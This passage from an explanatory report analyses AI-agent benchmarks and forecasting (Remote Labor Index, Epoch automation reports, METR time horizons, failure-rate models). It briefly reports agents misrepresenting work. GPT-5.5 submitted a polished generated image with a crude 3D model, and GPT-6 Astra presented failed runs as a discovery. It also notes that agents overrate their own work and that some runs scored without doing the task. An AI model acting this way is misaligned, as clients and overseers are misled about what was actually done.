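| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | Highest effort setting |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | "High" effort setting |

Fable 5's initial score was 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that score covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its final score of 15.8% implies that it passed about three of them.

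Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a limit of one hour per project and worked on computers that lacked much of the relevant software. The researchers later lengthened the limit considerably and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. So the hour limit was probably not the main reason for the low scores.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a very different set-up in use by summer 2026. The models ran in Claude Code or Codex, with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center added this critic because agents tend to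 overrate their own work.

The announcement includes no older model in the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 came from a better model and how much from better elicitation. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is clearer because both used the same scaffold. Fable 5 had a larger budget to offset its higher price per token, so that most projects could finish. Its 18 extra projects are good evidence that it is a better model.

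Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 is much bigger, at 56 projects, which is far more than chance would explain. Extra effort doesn't explain it either, since Fable 5.2 ran below its maximum effort setting. But Anthropic's product page lists the scores without the budgets or the graders and refers readers to a longer document for the methods. Anyone combining the November scores with the earlier ones should check the budgets and graders first. The order of the three models between 17.9% and 21.3% hardly matters, because with 240 projects, chance alone could move each score by about five points.

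### When the grader is wrong

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the agent on four earlier models until it passed about 3% of their work, as the human evaluators had. Then they tested it on two models they hadn't used to adjust it. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators. It passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, compared with 8.33% for the human evaluators.

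These errors can mislead a forecaster because they look like progress. If the Center had switched to the automated judge that summer, the best score before Fable 5 would have appeared to rise from 4% to almost 19%, and a check on the older models would have found nothing wrong with the judge. The judge was much better at ranking models than at estimating their rates. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with the human rankings across all the models. An automated score can therefore help show which model is better even when the score itself is badly wrong.

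One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how the AI judge went wrong. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted it with a crude, misshapen model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch this, but AI agents are still weak at operating that kind of software, so AI judges tend to miss the same faults that AI workers do.

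Human graders make mistakes too, and their published agreement rates are easy to misread. On the RLI, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, while GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time. But almost all the work on the RLI failed that year. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on difficult cases, and a model that passes 41% of the projects must produce many more such cases. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex. Their evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which is enough to spot an empty file but perhaps not a subtle error in an architectural plan.

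### Longer projects weren't harder

Agents' success on the RLI didn't fall as projects took the professional longer, and if anything it rose slightly, according to a later analysis by the Center for AI Safety. Brand and Burnham had thought in February that length was part of the reason agents did badly, along with the models' weakness at multimedia work. The Center's result is a problem for measures such as the time horizon, from the research organisation METR, which assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

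The hours people spend on RLI projects often go to fiddly manual work. A person who animates a product must adjust hundreds of small details, while an agent can sometimes do the equivalent in minutes by writing code. But agents still couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game. A 60-hour project may also involve fewer dependent decisions than a five-hour legal analysis, so it needn't be a long-horizon task in the sense that matters for running a business.

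The finding is limited because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 passed only 15 and 20 projects, too few to detect a weak relationship between project length and success, and because the freelancers reported their own hours. Still, it undermines the common argument that the RLI's low scores in 2025 are evidence that agents will master short jobs first and then progress to long ones, since the agents failed at short projects about as often as at long ones.

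### Work without a complete brief

GDPval and the RLI start after somebody has worked out what the job is and collected the files. Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the prompts and found that models did worse. The tests therefore leave out a part of office work that models do poorly.

APEX-Agents adds back some of the clutter of real work, because the agent must find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files from unrelated projects. The best score was 30% when Brand and Burnham reviewed the test in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on a revised version. The two scores are hard to compare exactly because the test changed, and an AI does the grading, but clutter alone doesn't seem to be a lasting obstacle.

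The Epoch Automation Reports go further, testing AI agents on the work of Epoch's own staff. The tasks include graphic design and research planning, and the agents had to gather context as an employee would. The project grew out of an attempt in February by the researcher Anson Ho to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. In October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the rubric Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues concluded that the work on every task would still have been sent back for revision or rejected outright.

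The missing 35% often included the part that mattered most. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but let them write so little that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Anyone who relied on the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the code and charts were. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still crammed so much into one chart that its point was lost. In general, the agents did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment.

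Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability, fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test. An agent can evidently improve a lot on well-specified projects, as Fable 5.2 did on the RLI, and still fall below the standard for work that it has to specify for itself.

A forecaster shouldn't rely too heavily on the zero, though. Epoch is one small research organisation, and it drops tasks such as basic chart-making once a model can do them. The remaining tasks are therefore always ones that AI can't yet do, however many it has already taken over. The standard is also demanding for a first draft, since managers send back plenty of first drafts written by people.

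### How a threshold hides progress and then shows a jump

An agent that gets 65% of a job right and one that gets 90% right may both score zero if the client needs all of it, so a pass rate can stay near zero for a long time while the work improves. Mazeika and colleagues could see the improvement in 2025 because they also had evaluators compare the agents with one another. They converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead here means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work nearly two times out of three, though the two were only four projects apart on the automation rate. Both scored far below the professionals, whose score the researchers set at 1,000.

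A simplified calculation shows where the jump comes from. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, the client accepts the work only if it meets all of them, and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. The agent's chance of passing is then its chance of meeting one requirement, raised to the 20th power.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the client accepts the project |
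|---|---|
| 65.0% | 0.02% |
| 83.2% | 2.5% |
| 91.2% | 15.8% |
| 95.7% | 41.5% |
| 98.9% | 80.2% |

The second, third and fourth rows match the best RLI scores of October 2025, summer 2026 and November 2026. The numbers in the right column appear to stagnate and then rise sharply, while the agent's error rate in the left column roughly halves each time, from about 17% to 9% and then to 4%. The jump therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the models, and they may have been improving during the years when scores were near the floor.

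Real requirements aren't independent. An agent that misreads the brief will fail several at once, and a client may forgive a small flaw. But the general pattern holds under quite different assumptions about the number of requirements. Under this model, going from 41% to 80% means cutting errors to about a quarter of their present level, which is about the same proportional reduction as going from 2.5% to 41%. Anyone who sees the score rise 39 points in a year and predicts another 39 the next year is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that errors will fall by a similar proportion again. If the score rises more slowly above 80%, this could just mean that few errors remain and reducing them further adds little to the score.

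The first row also helps explain why no task passed in Epoch's results. Agents that meet an average of 65% of rubric items should almost never meet all the items for a task. That average would probably have to rise a long way before any task passed, but more passes might then follow quickly.

### Why a rate of 16% doesn't mean 16% of remote work

The RLI covers only part of remote work, so Fable 5's score of 16% doesn't show that AI can do about a sixth of it. The benchmark includes only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out work that involves talking with the client (such as tutoring), work in teams (such as project management), and jobs whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's position in search results). Upwork is also a small and unusual part of remote work. Most people who work from home have an employer, colleagues and duties that were never written down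 in a brief.

The automation rate also gives every project equal weight, whatever its price. In 2025 Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Freelancers had earned less than $300 on average for each project it passed. A high automation rate could therefore come mainly from cheap jobs, so a forecast about wages or output needs the share by value.

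The failed projects also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, the 38 acceptable ones would have cost about $950 each, more than the $633 freelancers charged for the average project. The true figure must be lower, because most projects finished within the budget. But a client also has to review about six pieces of work for each acceptable one, and has to be able to recognise it.

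Some of the omissions make the rate understate AI's usefulness. Back-end programming, which the RLI excludes, is among the things AI does best. Work that a client would reject may still save a freelancer several hours if the faults are easy to fix. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly on these tests to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

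AI could save professionals time even at low success rates. Suppose a job takes seven hours, the average on GDPval, and a professional lets an AI try first, spends an hour checking the result and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. Ignoring the cost of the AI, this is worthwhile on average if the AI succeeds more than one time in seven, or about 14%. At a 41% success rate, the average saving is nearly two hours per job. If checking takes four hours instead, the AI has to succeed more than 57% of the time to save any time on average, so for many kinds of work the time spent checking matters as much as the automation rate.

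## Measuring AI by the length of task it can finish

A 41% score on the RLI and a 75.5% score on APEX-Agents have no common unit, and both tests will eventually saturate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert time, that METR predicts the AI will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When the tasks become too easy for models, METR can add longer ones and keep the same scale, so a single chart covers 2019 to the present.

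Forecasters rely heavily on this chart. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that the *AI 2027* team called the benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The chart is also the main evidence against assuming that agents will keep failing at long tasks, because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years.

METR chose task length as its measure of difficulty because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

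### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times professionals on each task. It hires people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt matters less than it would in an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for errors.

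METR staff then choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. They run the agent six times on each real task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got the points without doing the task, and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two is as big as the step from ten hours to 20. The chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours is

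p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview makes a convenient example. In May 2026 METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we take 16 hours as the exact figure, *b* comes out at 1, and the curve gives these chances:

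| Expert's time on the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 89% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |
| 160 hours | 9% |

So a model with a 16-hour horizon can still fail many tasks that take a person an afternoon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart leaves out reliability, which he sees as the main problem with these models. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The ten-minute figure in the table is therefore only inferred from the curve. Still, if both horizons grow at the same rate, the 99% horizon will stay at about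 a hundredth of the 50% one.

### What a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean

An agent's time horizon measures how hard a task it can finish, based on how long the task takes a person. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. Another agent could run for days on easy tasks without having a long horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

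A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and success rates on individual tasks can vary widely. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time to be two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that can learn which tasks are in the first group can hand them over with some confidence, but running the agent again is unlikely to help with the tasks it always fails.

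The task lengths are also based on how long newcomers take. METR's testers have never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the code could be much faster, by as much as ten times according to Naam. A 16-hour task in METR's tests might then take that employee about an hour and a half.

### Estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

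METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months. Most of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

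The starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. The revised estimates give growth of 3.6 times a year if the trend starts in 2019, 6.9 times if it starts in 2023 and about 17 times, or a doubling every 89 days, if it starts in 2024. A forecast that cites "the METR trend" without a starting year could mean any of these. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, put the recent pace at about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) took up a large part of developers' computing budgets.

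The estimates for individual models have wide margins of error:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
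| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. To find where a model starts to fail, testers need plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), since the test was nearly saturated. Lee reports that her colleague David Rein wrote, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice Opus 4.5's, but their intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the table whether progress had sped up. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

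On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. It focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

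These figures fit the faster trend better than the slower one. A horizon of 16 hours in early May would reach 40 hours around the start of October if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every seven months. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks and Mythos Preview's interval already included 40 hours.

### Weaker results where the work needs judgment

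The November update also covered work that a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

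Newsroom America reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. Both accounts can be true only if they refer to different bars, or if "borderline" counts as falling short. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that needs judgment to remain hard to establish.

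One likely reason for the gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as it can in much of programming and mathematics. It's harder to use when success is vague or takes months to show, as when choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. A doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's tasks is therefore weaker evidence about management or sales than about software.

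### Extending the trend by a year

The projected horizon equals the current horizon multiplied by 2 raised to the power of (months ahead ÷ doubling time in months). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year, so 16 hours becomes about 160. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles 1.71 times, so 16 hours becomes about 52. The next table shows the same calculation for the two ends of Mythos Preview's interval.

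| Horizon at the start | After one year, doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 28 hours | 59 hours | 86 hours |
| 16 hours | 52 hours | 110 hours | 160 hours |
| 55 hours | 180 hours | 380 hours | 550 hours |

The results range from less than a working week to more than three working months, even though every input comes from METR's estimates. At first, uncertainty about the starting point affects the results more than uncertainty about the growth rate, but the rate gradually comes to matter more. After two years, a starting point of 16 hours grows to about 170 hours at the slower rate and 1,600 hours, most of a working year, at the faster one.

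Forecasters may find it useful to estimate when the horizon will reach a chosen length, such as a working month of about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, that would take about a year at the faster rate and about two at the slower one. The upper end of Mythos Preview's interval is 6.5 times the lower end, a gap equal to ten months of progress at the faster rate or 19 at the slower. When an interval is this wide, it would be a mistake to move the forecast date by a full doubling time just because a new model's horizon is twice what was expected.

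All of this assumes that growth stays exponential. In its first paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. But it also notes that such a curve looks exponential early on, when small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The data so far therefore can't show whether there is a ceiling or where it would be.

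### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Most of his evidence for this comes from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score every result, so the tasks leave little room for value judgments. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and very few of the tasks carry a severe penalty for a single mistake.

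METR concedes most of this. Its paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

Witkin's conclusion doesn't follow from these differences alone, though, because a horizon that is shorter on messy work by a constant factor would only delay the trend. Suppose a forecaster cares about tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an employee who knows the project. For Mythos Preview, the 80% requirement cuts the horizon from 16 hours to four, and dividing by ten to account for the employee's knowledge leaves 24 minutes. This 40-fold reduction amounts to 5.3 doublings, which agents would make up in 19 months at the faster rate and in about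 three years at the slower one.

A more serious problem is that AI may improve more slowly at messy work than at clean tasks, which would make the handicap bigger every year. Naam, who puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, argues that this is already happening. Forecasters who disagree about the METR chart should probably spend less time on how clean its tasks are and more on whether AI is improving at both kinds of work at the same rate.

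### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Another complaint is that a handful of tasks can determine a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 included only six tasks that were two to four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar contests. A sudden jump in the horizon is therefore more convincing if the model also improves on tests with very different tasks.

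The January revision partly addressed this complaint. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper bound of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks, and the rest were estimates. Tasks of this length matter most for measuring the newest models.

Witkin also objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. If they are faster than ordinary professionals, METR records the tasks as shorter than they would be for most people, which makes the time horizons too low. That bias would understate AI's abilities, so it doesn't support the claim that the chart exaggerates them.

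In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much errors in the human times could affect the results. If the times for every task were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two testers, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look too short shifts the whole trend line down without changing its slope.

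The slope could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The recorded times would then be too short mainly for those tasks, and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data. Until the data are available, the doubling time is a much safer input to a forecast than the horizon of any one model.

### Equal ratios aren't equal steps

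The chart's logarithmic scale gives the same space to every tenfold increase in task length, which can lead readers to assume that all such increases are equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian let the data determine the shape of the line and found that difficulty rose in a roughly straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. So going from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

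Models crossed the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and December 2024, when o1's was 40 minutes by Lee's estimate. The chart probably exaggerates how much they improved in that period, which is part of the trend since 2023. But the later growth doesn't depend on the flat stretch. The horizon rose from two hours for o3 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview, doubling three times in a year, or once every four months. Using the ends of Mythos Preview's interval instead gives a doubling time between two and a half and six months.

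*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of extra ability, the way one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of extra heat. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or hitting a wall, therefore depend on the scale. The horizon can still help forecast a particular event, such as an agent completing half of METR's 160-hour tasks, but a straight line on the chart doesn't show whether economic effects will grow steadily. Those effects depend on how much paid work becomes possible at each task length, which the chart doesn't measure.

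### Other kinds of work, and the cost

METR's main estimates cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR compared other fields in 2025, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In that comparison, the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning tests but only about two minutes on tests of using a computer through its screen, perhaps because the agents had poor tools. Agents have since become much better at using computers this way, though they still struggle with the 3D software that some RLI projects require.

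These differences matter because most jobs mix several kinds of work. An agent that can write a week's worth of code might still get stuck on a supplier's badly designed ordering website, so a person would have to stay involved. The time a task takes a person doesn't predict its difficulty for AI in every field, since agents on the RLI failed at short projects about as often as at long ones. A forecaster applying a time horizon to accountants or architects needs an estimate based on tasks from those professions, not a conversion from the software figure.

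The time horizon also leaves out cost. An agent that succeeds on a 16-hour task counts the same whether the run costs $50 or $5,000. In July 2026 METR proposed a second measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget above which a person achieves more improvement than an AI for the same money. METR tried it on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster, which would have cost around $3,750 in human work.

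This was one contest, and the models started from a program people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. Even so, the result fits a pattern METR had seen in earlier tests, in which agents were quicker than people on small, cheap tasks but fell behind as the budget and difficulty grew. A firm deciding whether to replace staff would need to know where that crossover lies for its own work, which a time horizon in hours doesn't show.

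## Whether failure on long tasks is likely to last

A time horizon shows how often an agent fails at tasks of a given length, but not why. If a grading program rejected correct work, someone can fix the program in an afternoon, and the failure shouldn't change a forecast. If the model failed because it can't learn from experience the way an employee does, a solution might take years of research. A weak result should therefore delay a forecast only by the time needed to fix its cause.

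The table lists seven common causes of failure, each with a test that helps distinguish it from the others. A single failed run can have several causes.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Faulty benchmark | Have experts check the tasks and the grading, then rescore the models without the faulty tasks |
| Poor elicitation | Run the same model with a better scaffold, a larger budget or more memory |
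| Weak computer use | Let the agent do the same task through text commands instead of a screen |
| Small errors that add up | Measure success on each short stage, multiply the rates and compare the result with success on the whole task |
| Lost track of state | Correct the agent's earlier work partway through, or remind it of what it has forgotten, and let it continue |
| Poor planning | Give the agent a good plan and see whether it can carry it out |
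| Failure to learn on the job | Compare one long run with several fresh starts that use the same total time |

### Causes that are quick to fix

Errors in a benchmark can lower agents' scores substantially. τ-bench tests agents as customer service staff who change bookings and issue refunds. Of the 50 tasks in its airline part, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose significantly across the board without those tasks. The agents also seemed better at judging their own work, because they were no longer marked as overconfident for being sure of a correct answer.

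Automatic graders can be just as bad. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of coding tests in which an AI judge disagreed with hand-written graders on 1.4% of runs, but with graders that reused the original software project's tests on 32.4%.

Elicitation is also easy to check. Scores on the RLI rose with its new scaffold, though better models contributed too. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, separately tests one part of the set-up, the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a window of a million tokens (words or parts of words) than with one of 200,000. After 12 hours the gap was still 4.4 points, even though both versions could keep notes in files.

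Weak computer use will probably take longer to fix, but a fix is plausible. Agents have improved slowly at using websites, even though it's easy to check whether they ordered the right item. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the podcast, argues that this is because agents lack places to practise. Developers can copy a software project a thousand times and let agents practise on the copies, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout, and building imitation websites by hand takes a lot of labour. Patel expects fast progress once AI can write accurate imitations itself, so failure at computer use today is weak evidence about agents several years from now.

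### Small errors that add up

An agent can fail at long tasks without having any special trouble with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. Suppose its 50% horizon, T50, is 16 hours. A 32-hour task is then like two 16-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has a 25% chance of getting through both. A task of length *t* contains *t*/T50 such blocks, so the chance of success is

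p = 2^(−t/T50)

The length of task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate follows by solving for *t*:

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

For an 80% success rate, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, which gives 5.2 hours. For 99% it is 0.0145, which gives 14 minutes.

Ord found that this formula fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. If it's right, agents fail at long tasks because they have more chances to make a mistake and seldom recover from one. Halving the failure rate would then double the horizon at every success rate, without a separate breakthrough on long tasks.

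For an agent to complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time, its 99% horizon would still have to grow from 14 minutes to 16 hours, which is about six doublings. That would take 22 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and a little over three and a half years if they double every seven months.

### Failure rates that change during a task

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by another researcher's analysis, which used a Weibull curve:

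p = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-rate formula. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. When *k* is above 1, the failure rate rises. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for people.

The next table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The last column uses METR's logistic curve for Claude Mythos Preview.

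| | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 18% | 30% | 29% |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The Weibull curve predicts much higher success rates than the constant rate on very long tasks, but much shorter horizons at high reliability. With the Weibull curve, reaching 99% on 16-hour tasks takes about ten doublings instead of six, or three years at the faster pace and nearly six at the slower one. METR's data can't show which curve is right, because most of the data lie in the middle, where the curves are close together. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". If a forecast requires agents that almost never fail, the choice of curve alone can shift it by about one to two and a half years,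 depending on the pace.

The apparent fall in the failure rate may also come from averaging easy and hard tasks together. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of four hours, and that the agent's failure rate stays constant within each task. The agent completes 45% of 16-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 20% of 32-hour tasks, but it completes 36% because the easy tasks keep the average up. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

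*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, and proposes running each task repeatedly to learn more. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a task on both of two runs as to pass a task of double the length on a single run. If the task that matches the two-run chance is less than double the length, the failure rate rises during the task. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the matching task was typically about 1.3 times as long. In the second release, results were unclear for every leading model on the tasks for which METR had timed people. The result from the first release could also mean that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. Separating the two explanations would require testing agents on several lengths of the same task.

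### When the whole goes worse than the parts

Peng and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a task's length causes failures beyond those expected from ordinary errors. Testers split a long task into stages and have the agent start each stage from correct earlier work. Multiplying the success rates for the stages gives the expected success rate for the whole task. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected success rate to the actual one.

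If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, its expected success rate on a job that requires all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes the whole job 41% of the time, the residual is zero, and the agent only needs to get better at single repairs. If it completes the job only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. In that case something else also went wrong, and identifying it requires further tests, such as clearing the agent's history or correcting its earlier work.

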